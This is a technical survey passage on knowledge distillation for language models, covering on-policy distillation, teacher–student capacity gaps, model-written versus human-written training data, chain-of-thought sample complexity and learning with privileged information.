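On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea with soft labels. For each position in the student's attempt, the teacher returns its own probabilities, given the text the student had written up to that point. The training program compares the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student's parameters, and the adjusted student writes the next attempts. The loss is the sum of the reverse KL divergences at all positions, averaged over the student's attempts:

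Loss = average of Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

where pₜ and qₜ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the token at position t.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 6 × 7 − 4?" and the student writes "48 − 4 = 44", with one token for each number or symbol. The probabilities below are invented. Both models divide all their probability between 48 and 42 at the first position, and between 44 and 46 at the last.

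| Token written | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score of this token, log₂(p/q) | KL divergence at this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 50% | 1% | 5.64 | 2.33 |
| −, 4 and = | same as teacher | same as student | 0 | 0 |
| 44 | 80% | 96% | −0.26 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 5.38 | 2.58 |

Almost the whole loss comes from "48", where the mistake occurred. The final "44" is wrong as an answer to the prompt but correct for 48 − 4, so the teacher gives it a high probability, and training makes the student slightly more likely to write it after "48". Thinking Machines show the same pattern in a real attempt, where the student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

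Many training programs use only the score of the token the student wrote, so the teacher needs to return only one number per position. This gives a noisier estimate of the divergence, but one that is correct on average. At the first position, the score is 5.64 when the student writes "48" and −0.99 when it writes "42", and the mean of the two is the divergence of 2.33. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that this single score worked about as well as a comparison over the student's 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens.

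A high score shows that the teacher thinks a token much less likely than the student does, but it doesn't show what should replace it. Song and Zheng explain that an update that makes one token less likely raises the values from which the network computes the other tokens' probabilities, in proportion to the probability the student already gives each of them. In the example, nearly all of that increase goes to "42". If the student had given "42" a probability of one in a million, the increase would have gone to other wrong numbers. This is one reason developers often train the student on answers written by a teacher first, so that good tokens already have some probability. Thinking Machines' main experiment began by training the student on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts.

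### One reward for the whole attempt

Reinforcement learning would give the attempt "48 − 4 = 44" a single reward of zero. The student would become less likely to write each of the five tokens, although four of them were reasonable. A verdict of right or wrong contains at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is. Thinking Machines argue that distillation provides more bits as the number of tokens grows.

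The Qwen3 family's tenfold saving in processor time comes from a comparison in its technical report, which Thinking Machines reproduce. Both methods continued from a student already trained on a teacher's answers:

| Training | Score on AIME 2024 | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers only | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

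In this comparison, distillation both gives more detailed feedback and draws on a stronger model. Thinking Machines separated these two effects by using a teacher of the same size as the student. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 updates, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Each update also took less computation because distillation used fewer and shorter attempts. Overall, distillation needed 50 to 100 times less computation.

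That figure leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. In Thinking Machines' interpretation, reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, and copying a strategy takes much less computation than finding it. Distillation is therefore an efficient way to pass on an ability that some model already has, but it trains the student to match the teacher, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

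### Training on a single problem

A student may not need many prompts if the teacher grades every token of its attempts. Thinking Machines trained the same kind of student on one randomly chosen calculus problem, with 20 updates of 256 attempts each, and the student approximately matched its teacher on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues' single-prompt runs also suggest that a student may not need many prompts.

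*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) investigated why this method works by training a student on either a single mathematics problem or about 17,000, with 64 attempts per update in both runs. The student had 1.5 billion parameters, and the teacher was a copy of it that had gone through further reinforcement learning. The student's average score on three mathematics tests started at 59.1. After 300 updates, it was 68.5 with one problem and 69.8 with the full set, so one problem gave 87% of the full gain. After 1,000 updates, the scores were 68.4 and 72.1, and one problem gave only 72% of the full gain.

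The choice of problem mattered little. The student solved an easy problem in nearly every attempt and a hard one in none, yet training on either produced similar gains. Reinforcement learning with one reward per attempt could not do this, because it has nothing to compare when all attempts succeed or all fail. When Fu and colleagues ran both methods on the same problem of medium difficulty, distillation gained more than twice as much over 1,000 updates. Training on single prompts also closed 73% of the gap between student and teacher in programming, 66% in following instructions and 64% in using software tools.

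To explain these gains, Fu and colleagues counted states instead of problems. A state is the prompt together with everything the student has written so far, and the teacher provides a target for each one. In 300 updates the student makes 19,200 attempts, so even one problem yields millions of states. Many of them are nearly alike, so the researchers represented each state by the teacher's internal activity at that point, sorted the states from the full-data run into 200 clusters, and counted how many of those clusters another run reached. They call this measure state coverage.

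| Problems | State coverage after 300 updates | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 66.9 |
| 16, chosen to be different | 98.9% | 70.9 |
| 16, all similar | about 77% | 69.9 |
| About 17,000 | 100% | 70.8 |

Training on 16 varied problems thus worked as well as training on the full set. The same was true when one student learned mathematics, programming and instruction-following from three teachers at once. It scored an average of 52.9 with 16 prompts per subject and 52.8 with the full data.

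The 71.5% and the 87% come from different runs. In the table's runs, which used only the score of the written token, one problem gave about two thirds of the full gain. Coverage also depends on how finely the researchers divide the states. With 500 clusters, one problem reached 56.4% and 16 problems reached 90.4%. Coverage predicts accuracy only loosely, since the 16 similar problems missed almost a quarter of the clusters but scored one point lower than the varied ones.

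The prompt does not need to contain a problem. Fu and colleagues gave the student either an empty message followed by the marker that opens its reasoning, or ordinary chat messages, of which only 0.17% concerned mathematics. The results stayed within about a point of those from real mathematics problems. Apparently the prompt mainly serves to start the student reasoning, so that the teacher has something to score.

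Although one problem supplies so much material, training still takes hundreds of updates, and progress slows along the way. Fu and colleagues measured the average gap between the logarithms of the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the tokens the student wrote. They call the share of this gap that one update closes the absorption rate. By the 200th update, this rate had fallen to between a sixth and a quarter of its value at the 50th, whether the student trained on 1, 4, 16 or 17,000 problems. Between the 30th and the 300th update, all four runs closed 78% to 84% of the gap. A student that trained repeatedly on the same 64 attempts also improved for about 200 updates before it stopped improving, so fresh attempts were not what kept the training going.

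Fu and colleagues conclude that data is plentiful but the student learns from it slowly. The claim that data is plentiful is well supported for prompts, at least when the teacher is closely related to the student. The slow learning depends partly on their settings. Doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, roughly halved the number of updates needed, and Thinking Machines' student needed only 20 larger batches. But learning slowed in the same pattern at every learning rate Fu and colleagues tried, and they do not know why.

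### More tokens, but less new information

Counting bits by the token assumes that each token teaches something new. Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, using the same student, teacher and medium problem as Fu and colleagues. They saved 64 attempts from the untrained student and trained copies of it on only the first 128, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 7,168 tokens of each. Accuracy rose with length at first but improved little beyond 1,024 tokens, even though the longest setting had up to seven times as many supervised tokens.

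The later tokens provided either little training signal or the same signal as the earlier ones. To find out which, Yao and colleagues split the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained a separate student on each. They then measured how much of the log-probability gap between student and teacher had closed in every block.

| Trained on | Gap closed in block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Accuracy |
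|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.7% | 63.9% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 56.5% |
| Block 2 | 66.8% | 92.2% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Block 3 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 92.0% | 65.8% | 55.4% |
| Block 4 | 54.2% | 66.1% | 67.2% | 91.7% | 52.6% |

The student learned the last block as thoroughly as the first, so the later tokens also contained something to learn. But training on any one block also closed 46.5% to 70.4% of the gap with the teacher in the other blocks, so much of what the student learns is the same throughout an attempt. These percentages measure agreement with the teacher on saved text, which doesn't translate directly into accuracy. The student trained on the fourth block matched the teacher almost perfectly on that block but had the lowest test score.

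The overlap arises because different parts of an attempt change the student's parameters in broadly similar directions. Yao and colleagues found an average cosine similarity between these changes of 0.53 in mathematics and 0.68 in programming (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). After they subtracted the shared direction, the remaining changes were fairly consistent between separate groups of attempts for the first 128 tokens, at 0.79, but almost unrelated beyond 1,024 tokens, at 0.07. Late in an attempt, then, the teacher's scores mostly move the student further in the shared direction and add corrections specific to that attempt.

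However, when Yao and colleagues trained on many problems with fresh attempts, stopping the student at 1,024 tokens nearly every time lowered its final accuracy from 62.5% to 58.2%. Choosing the limit at random for each batch, with short limits more common than long ones, gave 63.2% with about 45% of the usual compute. Programming needed longer attempts, and the best setting there used about 60% as much compute as full-length training.

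### When a better teacher does not help

Li and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of two teachers. The first teacher was a copy of the student improved by reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between their scores. The student gained nothing from the second teacher, which had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher than the first, but came from the same training process as the student, without the additional reinforcement learning.

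Li and colleagues then reversed the roles and used the improved small model as the student. With the 7-billion-parameter model as its teacher, it lost almost all its gains from reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored higher than the student. The original small model, which was much weaker, had nearly the same effect as a teacher, so a teacher's test score is a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. The researchers conclude that the student copies a way of reasoning, and that a larger model with the same training may reason in the same way but more accurately.

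The failed teacher's average scores separated the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones slightly better than the successful teacher's did. Li and colleagues suggest that it failed because its corrections at different tokens pulled the student's parameters in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they have not tested this.

Some evidence also suggests that the teacher's knowledge is not the only source of improvement. Yao and colleagues cite experiments by Ding and Zhang in which students improved substantially even with noisy teachers, and training without any teacher reproduced part of the gain. Together with Fu and colleagues' results with empty prompts, these experiments make it hard to tell how much of a gain is new ability and how much is more reliable use of what the student could already do.

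Even a teacher with something to teach can fail if it reasons too differently from the student. Li and colleagues compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. The teacher whose most probable tokens overlapped more with the student's produced the better student. The other student never caught up, even after its overlap with its teacher had risen to the same level. Training the student on 200,000 of the mismatched teacher's answers before the grading began raised both the initial overlap and the final accuracy.

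Wu, Han and Cai (2026) argue in *Lightning OPD* that the teacher that scores the student's attempts should also write those first answers. They proved that using two different teachers can bias the updates, and that the difference between the teachers' probabilities limits this bias. They point out that Thinking Machines used one model to write the initial answers and another to score the attempts. With a single teacher, Wu and colleagues could compute all the scores once, on attempts the student wrote before this stage of training, because the student changed little afterwards. An 8-billion-parameter student reached 69.9% on AIME 2024 in 30 processor hours, while standard on-policy distillation took 120 hours for a comparable result.

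DAgger's condition that the expert must be able to recover from the student's mistakes matters again when attempts are very long. Li and colleagues cut off student attempts of more than 16,000 tokens at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's own. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher. Attempts this long may be unusually muddled, so the decline could be gentler elsewhere. Training showed a similar limit, however. Students did best when the maximum length was 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable, and in the longest runs the student's uncertainty rose first at the end of its attempts and then progressively earlier.

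## Do model-written answers teach better than human-written ones?

A developer who uses another company's model as a teacher often gets only its finished text, without token probabilities. The student then trains on every token as a hard label, as it would on human-written text, and the teacher can't reduce noise by giving soft labels or grading the student's own attempts. But a model's answers often still train a student better than human answers to the same questions, even when all the human answers are correct.

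Researchers have proposed three reasons why model-written answers can train a student model with less data than human-written ones. A model may spell out intermediate steps that a person would skip. Its answers are also more consistent in style than those of a group of people, so the student has less variation to learn from a few examples. Finally, its wording may be closer to what the student would already write, so training has less to change.

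### What the working is worth

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the value of intermediate steps mathematically. It compares a student trained only on final answers with one trained on the chain of thought, meaning every token the teacher wrote on the way to the answer. Both are tested only on the final answer. The teacher is a fixed rule that takes the text so far and produces the next token. It runs T times, and the last token is the answer.

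The student knows which family of rules the teacher's rule belongs to. Joshi and colleagues measure how flexible this family is by its VC dimension D, the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a rule for every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. For a given accuracy, the number of examples the student needs grows at most in proportion to

Final answers only: D · T

Whole chains: D · log T

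Some families need that many answers. For any VC dimension D and chain length T, there is a family for which a student given fewer than DT/2 final answers can be wrong on at least a quarter of new prompts, whatever method it uses. With a VC dimension of 10 and chains of 1,000 tokens, DT/2 is 5,000 answers.

Chains help because the same rule produces every token. A chain of 1,000 tokens shows 1,000 applications of the rule, while the answer shows only their combined effect. If each step had its own rule, the student would need more examples for longer chains, even if it saw every step. The assumption of a single rule fits language models, which use the same parameters at every step. Chains can also reduce computation. If a student can efficiently find a rule that fits single steps, it can also efficiently find one that fits whole chains, but not necessarily one that fits answers alone.

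In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) removed the remaining logarithm, showing that the number of examples needed with whole chains does not depend on length. They also showed that with answers alone, depending on the family of rules, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to length, or grow at almost any rate in between. The value of including the working therefore differs greatly from task to task.

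When the family contains a finite number of rules, Joshi and colleagues' bound is the same with and without chains, so it doesn't reflect what a chain reveals. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) uses a finer measure, which leap years can illustrate. Suppose the student knows that the teacher follows one of two rules. The short rule checks only whether 4 divides the year. If it does, the full rule goes on to check 100 and, if necessary, 400. The two rules give different answers for just 3 years in every 400, such as 1900, but their working differs for every year that 4 divides, a quarter of all years. With years chosen at random, the student needs 398 answers to have a 95% chance of finding out which rule the teacher follows, but only 11 worked solutions.

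For any finite set of candidate rules, Altabaa and colleagues prove that the student will have an error of at most ε, except with probability δ, after

n = [log(number of rules) + log(1/δ)] / I(ε)

examples. To find I(ε), take each rule that gives wrong answers on more than a share ε of prompts, and compute the probability that its working and answer both match the teacher's on a random prompt. I(ε) is the negative logarithm of the largest of these probabilities. For the leap-year rules it is 0.288 with the working and 0.0075 without, so one worked solution is worth about 38 bare answers.

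Altabaa and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the teacher was a small machine that reads ten symbols, changes its internal state after each, and finally accepts or rejects the string. The formula predicted that adding a list of the states would make each example about 600 times as valuable, and the simulated students needed between 100 and 1,000 times fewer examples. For a simpler rule that computes each of 16 binary tokens from the previous eight, the formula predicted a sixfold reduction in examples, and the students achieved a reduction of about fivefold. Most of the benefit came from the early part of the working, much as Yao and colleagues found for the first tokens of a student's own attempts.

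Training on the working can also do harm. If the student can learn the answers but can't reproduce the working, training it to match both may leave it with no guarantee of correct answers, even though training on the answers alone would have been enough.

Under this theory, a person's solution teaches as well as a model's if it contains the same steps. Model-written solutions are better only to the extent that people leave steps out.

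### Fifty problems solved by a model and by people

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tested whether people's answers teach as well as a model's when people write down all their thinking. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B, on different sets of solutions to 50 hard mathematics problems from an online forum. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same developer that writes long, exploratory working before it answers, wrote one set. It attempted each problem 512 times, and the researchers kept one attempt with the correct answer. Volunteers who had once competed in mathematics wrote another set, with instructions to document their thinking in great detail.

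The researchers then gave each student 256 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. They also tried solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model that doesn't write out long reasoning.

| Training solutions | Number | Accuracy of one attempt | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| People, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| People, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
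| People, fourth version, edited by a model | 50 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary model | 2,499 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| None (20 reasoning-model solutions in the prompt) | 0 | 5.4% | 13.3% |

After training on only twenty of the reasoning model's solutions, the student scored 17.1% and 27.7%, ahead of a specialised mathematics model more than twice its size. After training on fifty human solutions, it scored about the same as it had with no training and examples in its prompt. Current models do far better on such problems, but the difference between training sets is the relevant result here.

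The human solutions were detailed, averaging 2,700 to 3,200 tokens compared with about 3,400 for the reasoning model's. The volunteers also revised them three times, but none of the revisions helped. They added headings that marked a first approach, an obstacle and a new attempt, then added a section on easy special cases, and finally rearranged the steps into the order in which someone might discover them.

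Fifty of the model's solutions with wrong final answers taught the student just as well (21.2% and 33.6%), so correct answers did not explain the model's advantage either. Removing the ten most common phrases like "but wait" made little difference, as did using five solutions to each of ten problems instead of one to each of fifty. Longer solutions did raise the majority-vote score, from 27.0% at about 2,400 tokens to 37.1% at about 7,900.

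Du and colleagues suspect that uniformity is part of the explanation, because several volunteers with different styles wrote the human solutions. When a language model edited the fourth version, instructed to keep the text and only add reasoning steps, single-attempt accuracy rose from 4.5% to 7.8% with one prompt and to 10.0% with another.

But uniformity can't be enough. The ordinary model's solutions were uniform and 50 times as numerous, yet the student learned far less from them than from the reasoning model's. They were probably familiar too, since they came from a model closely related to the student. In the table, the students trained on the ordinary model's solutions and on the first human version had nearly the same accuracy by majority vote, but single attempts by the ordinary model's student were right more than twice as often. Uniform examples may have made the student more consistent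 without enabling it to solve harder problems.

Unlike both alternatives, the reasoning model's text records a search as it happens. Du and colleagues point out that people usually write a solution after they have found it, and put conclusions before the steps that led to them. The fourth version put the steps first, but it was still a reconstruction. A recording of people thinking aloud would be a fairer comparison, but the experiment did not include one. The experiment also used only one student model, from the same developer as the successful teacher, so some of the advantage could still come from familiarity.

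### Familiar wording

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) tested familiarity directly, using models that are now several generations old. The researchers trained two students, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B, on up to 1,000 questions per task in arithmetic, algebra, common sense and programming, with answers written by people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the task they trained for, students scored higher with model-written answers than with human-written ones in 19 of 20 comparisons. Mistral solved 41.3% of arithmetic word problems before training, 43.4% after training on human solutions and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's.

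Ren and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives each token. A perplexity of 2 means the student's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. For both students, model-written answers had lower perplexity than human ones, whichever model had written them. One possible reason is that language models learn from much of the same text.

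Extra detail did not explain the gains. On algebra, Mistral reached 30.2% with GPT-4's plain solutions, which averaged 329 tokens, but only 23.9% with step-by-step solutions of 452 tokens and 22.3% with human solutions that GPT-4 expanded to 484 tokens. This does not contradict the theory of chains, which counts only steps that help distinguish the right rule from wrong ones, not extra sentences around those steps.

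In a more direct test, GPT-4 or Claude answered each question and then paraphrased its answer, and the researchers sorted the versions by perplexity. For GPT-4's algebra solutions, the versions more familiar to Mistral (perplexity 2.10) led to 30.3% accuracy, while the less familiar ones (perplexity 4.66) led to 23.1%. Familiar wording led to higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons, though once by only a tenth of a percentage point. An unusual paraphrase may also be a clumsier explanation, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of familiarity.

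Ren and colleagues also had Mistral rewrite the human solutions in its own style, without a stronger model, and kept the versions that still reached the right answer. Training on these rewrites gave Mistral 51.0% accuracy on word problems, compared with 43.4% for the originals, even though the filter removed about a quarter of the solutions. That gain is nearly half of the advantage that GPT-4's answers had over human ones. In another variant, Mistral answered first and GPT-4 corrected only the mistakes. Training on the corrected answers gave 56.2% on word problems and 31.4% on algebra, close to the 59.7% and 30.2% from GPT-4's own answers.

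More recent work also finds that training on unfamiliar text can be less effective. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model to read and write single bytes. In pilot experiments, its developers tried to shorten the reasoning a model writes out without making the model less accurate. Training on the model's own current correct outputs left accuracy unchanged at 49%. Four recipes that used text from other authors lowered accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points, regardless of the text's quality. Even the model's own outputs from one training stage earlier had the same effect as text from other authors. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports a milder effect in two image-interpreting models, Qwen and LLaVA. Each tended to learn best from data it had generated itself, but data from the other model still improved it.

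However, a model learns nothing new from familiar text alone. In the first of these experiments, training on the most familiar text possible preserved the model's accuracy but didn't raise it. Models can improve by training on their own solutions after filtering, but then the new information comes from the filter. GPT-4's small corrections worked well because they put new content into wording to which the student already assigned high probability.

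### Copied style, copied ability

A student model can also learn a teacher's style without its competence. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on the outputs of systems such as ChatGPT. The training made them better at following instructions and brought them closer to their teachers in style and persona, but they still fell short in factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble seeing the difference. Asking people which answer they like can therefore overrate a student, since imitation transfers fluent style most easily.

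Later results with long reasoning are more favourable to model-written answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The distilled version could solve problems that the original could not solve even in many attempts. Reinforcement learning mainly made the original more reliable on problems it could already solve.

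These findings probably differ because of what the students saw. The earlier imitators learned mostly from short replies, which reveal little about how the teacher reached them. DeepSeek-R1's student saw the working, which should bring a large benefit according to the theory of chains. But working can't supply facts that the student lacks. Du and colleagues note that a few dozen solutions are unlikely to teach a model much new mathematics, and that the student more likely learned a different way to use what it knew. A student that knows little about the subject has less to draw on. Long working may also become a mannerism. *RLKD* (2025) cites studies in which models trained on a teacher's reasoning imitated it rigidly instead of reasoning for themselves.

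### Teachers that are too strong

Du and colleagues repeated their experiment with students of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The solutions that had greatly improved the 32-billion-parameter model left both smaller models no better than the baseline, or worse. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found more widely that small models often learned less from long reasoning, or from a large teacher, than from shorter solutions or a smaller teacher. The disadvantage was greater for models not already trained to follow instructions, and smaller for models that already specialised in mathematics.

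Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues measured it in the training of general language models, where the student saw the teacher's full probabilities, so the effect does not depend on finished text. Their formula has the form

student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation gap

where loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A better teacher reduces the first term. But in every case they examined, a better teacher was also harder to match, and beyond some point the imitation gap grew faster than the teacher's loss fell. The student then got worse as its teacher improved. The turning point depends on how well each model can learn, given its size and training data, and not on size alone. A large teacher with little training can suit a small student, because only the teacher's loss enters the formula.

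Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, offer an explanation based on how well the targets fit the student. They define the complexity of a set of targets as

Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y

where Y lists the targets and K records how similar the student's network considers each pair of examples. Suppose two examples have a similarity of 0.8, on a scale where each has a similarity of 1 with itself. If both have the target +1, the complexity is 1.1. If one has +1 and the other −1, it is 10, because the student has to separate two things it regards as nearly alike.

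Their bound on the student's error is the sum of the teacher's error, a penalty for failing to match the teacher clearly, and a term that grows with this complexity. A sufficiently accurate teacher can therefore help by giving targets that are simpler than the original labels. For a student much weaker than its teacher, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that the teacher's final predictions were often as complex as the original labels, especially early in training, so the benefit disappeared. They had more success when the student learned from versions of the teacher saved during its training, in order, starting with the simplest. Their experiments used image classifiers, so it is uncertain whether the same measure explains the failures with long reasoning. But that explanation is consistent with Ren and colleagues' results on wording, and with the mismatched teachers in on-policy distillation,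 where the student also learned little from a capable teacher that reasoned too differently.

### When human answers win

Because of the bias term in Menon and colleagues' bound, a student with enough human answers should do better without the teacher. A rough calculation shows where the balance tips. Suppose the error of a student trained on n human labels is √(d/n), where d measures how much the student has to learn, and the teacher's mistakes add a fixed error b. If the teacher can label unlimited examples, b is all that remains of its student's error. Human labels win when √(d/n) is less than b, which means when

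n > d/b²

For d = 100, the crossover comes at 10,000 human labels if the teacher's bias is 0.1, 40,000 if it is 0.05, and 250,000 if it is 0.02. Halving the bias quadruples the number of human labels needed to match the teacher.

The crossover depends on the formula's assumptions. If human labels are consistent and the student can represent the correct rule exactly, the error can fall as d/n, and the crossover drops to d/b, or 2,000 labels for a bias of 0.05. If the teacher labels only m examples, its student also has a sampling error, and human labels give a lower error when √(d/n) is less than b + √(d/m). With a bias of 0.05 and 10,000 teacher labels, about 4,400 human labels are enough. The calculation also assumes that a human label and a teacher label are equally useful apart from the bias, so the teacher's only possible advantage is having more labels. The teacher's fuller working and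 more familiar wording make each of its answers more useful, which raises the crossover.

Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Double Descent*, proved a bound with the same structure, except that its fixed part also includes an error from the student's limited capacity. In their experiments, a large teacher network learned from human-labelled pictures and then assigned hard labels to a larger set. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the teacher learned from about 256,000 examples and labelled about a million more. Small students trained on its labels beat networks of the same design trained on the smaller human-labelled set. The same happened with pictures of house numbers, where the teacher labelled seven times as many examples as it had learned from. On CIFAR-10, where it labelled only twice as many, the students had no advantage.

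A simulation by de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, shows a crossover at a much smaller scale. They drew points from two overlapping clouds and estimated the centre of each, using either soft labels or hard labels that were always correct. Soft labels that gave the exact probabilities produced better estimates at every sample size from 4 to 10,000. They then added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to only the soft labels. The soft labels were still better for small samples, but the two were about equal at 50 samples, and the hard labels were better beyond that.

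The noise was positive as often as negative, but de Vries and Thierens cut off any probability it pushed below 0 or above 1. A value near zero could then rise by more than it could fall. This left a bias that would not average out over any number of samples, which probably explains the crossover. The figure of 50 applies only to this easy two-class problem, where d is very small.

A developer can combine model-written and human-written answers. *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (Ji and Zhu, 2020) analysed students that train on a weighted mixture of the teacher's soft labels and true hard labels. The hard labels didn't help when the teacher was perfect, but when it was imperfect, a small share of them corrected individual mistakes that the student would otherwise have copied. Scarce human labels are therefore most useful where the teacher is likely to be wrong.

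Human text also keeps an advantage in some subjects. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares models trained from scratch on web text with models trained on text from each of four small generators. All four generated texts led to higher scores on science questions (about 22, compared with 15 for web text) and on a reading comprehension test. Web text did better on three tests of everyday common sense. On one of them, which asks for the likely continuation of a scene, it scored 9.3, and the generated texts scored between 7.5 and 7.8. The developers of the byte-based model similarly took the examples of conversation from the model itself, but 54% of the bytes it learned to predict came from Wikipedia, which supplied the factual knowledge.

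### Charging for the teacher's own training

All these comparisons treat the teacher as free. Busbridge and colleagues also worked out what happens to the computing budget when it is not. Leaving out small corrections, the total is

6 · Nₛ · Dₛ + 2 · Nₜ · Dₛ + 6 · Nₜ · Dₜ

where Nₛ and Nₜ are the numbers of parameters of the student and the teacher, and Dₛ and Dₜ are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's work in producing probabilities for the student, and the third is the teacher's own training.

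Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from a teacher with 7 billion, and each trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, computing the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens takes 2.8 × 10²⁰, and training the teacher takes 5.9 × 10²¹. With the same total compute, a developer could train the student directly on about a trillion tokens of ordinary text instead of 20 billion tokens with a teacher.

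Busbridge and colleagues found that when the compute budget included training the teacher and the teacher had only one student, training the student directly always gave a better result, even compared with using the best possible teacher for that budget. When the budget had to cover both training and running the teacher, the best teacher size grew with the budget only until it was slightly larger than the student, because a bigger teacher took too much compute to run.

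When a teacher already exists, distillation outperforms direct training up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student. Sharing a teacher has a similar effect. If 100 students shared the 7-billion-parameter teacher in the example, each would account for a hundredth of the compute used to train it, and the alternative for each would be direct training on about 76 billion tokens instead of a trillion.

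## What does a teacher gain from information the student will not have?

A teacher does not have to be larger than its student if it sees extra information during training, and many datasets already contain such information. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of predicting, before an operation, how a patient will be doing three weeks later. The records of earlier patients also describe complications during surgery and symptoms in the weeks after it. A doctor does not have these details about a new patient before the operation, but a training program can use them for earlier patients.

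### Explanations that point out misleading examples

Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed a theory of learning from such privileged information. Each training example consists of the ordinary information x, the privileged information x*, and the correct label y. The learner must find a rule that predicts y from x alone.

Vapnik and Izmailov's argument starts from two rates at which a learner's error can fall as it sees more examples. Let n be the number of examples and h the VC dimension of the set of rules the learner can choose from. If one of these rules fits every training example, the bound on the learner's error shrinks in proportion to h/n. If none does, the excess error shrinks only in proportion to √(h/n). As an illustration, they compare needing 320 examples at the fast rate with needing 100,000 at the slow one.

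They suspect that the slow rate comes from having too much to estimate. A support vector machine, the method they study, separates two classes with a flat boundary. When some examples fall on the wrong side, it has to estimate both the position of the boundary and how far each example misses its proper place, which is called the slack. It then always has more unknowns than examples. If a teacher could supply the slacks, the fast rate would return. In the surgery example, a healthy patient who did badly because of a rare accident in the operating room would have a large slack, so the learner would not change its rule to fit that case.

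No real teacher knows the slacks. But a surgeon's report might mention the accident, and a simple function of the report could then estimate the slack. For a learner that fits both functions together, the theory gives, up to logarithmic factors,

P(error) ≤ P(the correcting function signals a misleading example) + constant · (h + h*)/n

where h* is the VC dimension of the correcting functions. The learner also has to find the best correcting function, ordinarily at the slow rate. Vapnik and Izmailov's fast overall rate therefore depends on what they call a guess, that a good teacher will choose explanations from which this function is quick to learn.

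Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, extended the theory and gave conditions for much faster learning. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found a mistake in that work, which had claimed that the VC dimension of the combined problem is the sum of the two separate dimensions. They constructed a case where both are d and the combination has 3d. They also proved that worst-case guarantees can't improve on ordinary training unless the functions of the privileged information are about as simple as the student's rules, or simpler. Very detailed information, such as a sharp image of something the student will see only in a blurred one, comes with no such guarantee.

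### When the student can follow the teacher

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, connected this theory to distillation. In their method, a teacher learns to predict y from x*, then writes a soft label for every training example, and a student learns to match these labels from x. They assume that the errors shrink at the following rates:

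Student alone: Cₛ/√n + εₛ

Teacher: Cₜ/n + εₜ

Student copying the teacher: Cₛ/n^α + εₗ, with α between ½ and 1

Cₛ and Cₜ measure how flexible the student and the teacher are, and each ε is an error that remains however many examples there are. Adding the last two lines bounds the error of the taught student, so the teacher helps if

(Cₛ + Cₜ)/n^α + εₗ + εₜ < Cₛ/√n + εₛ

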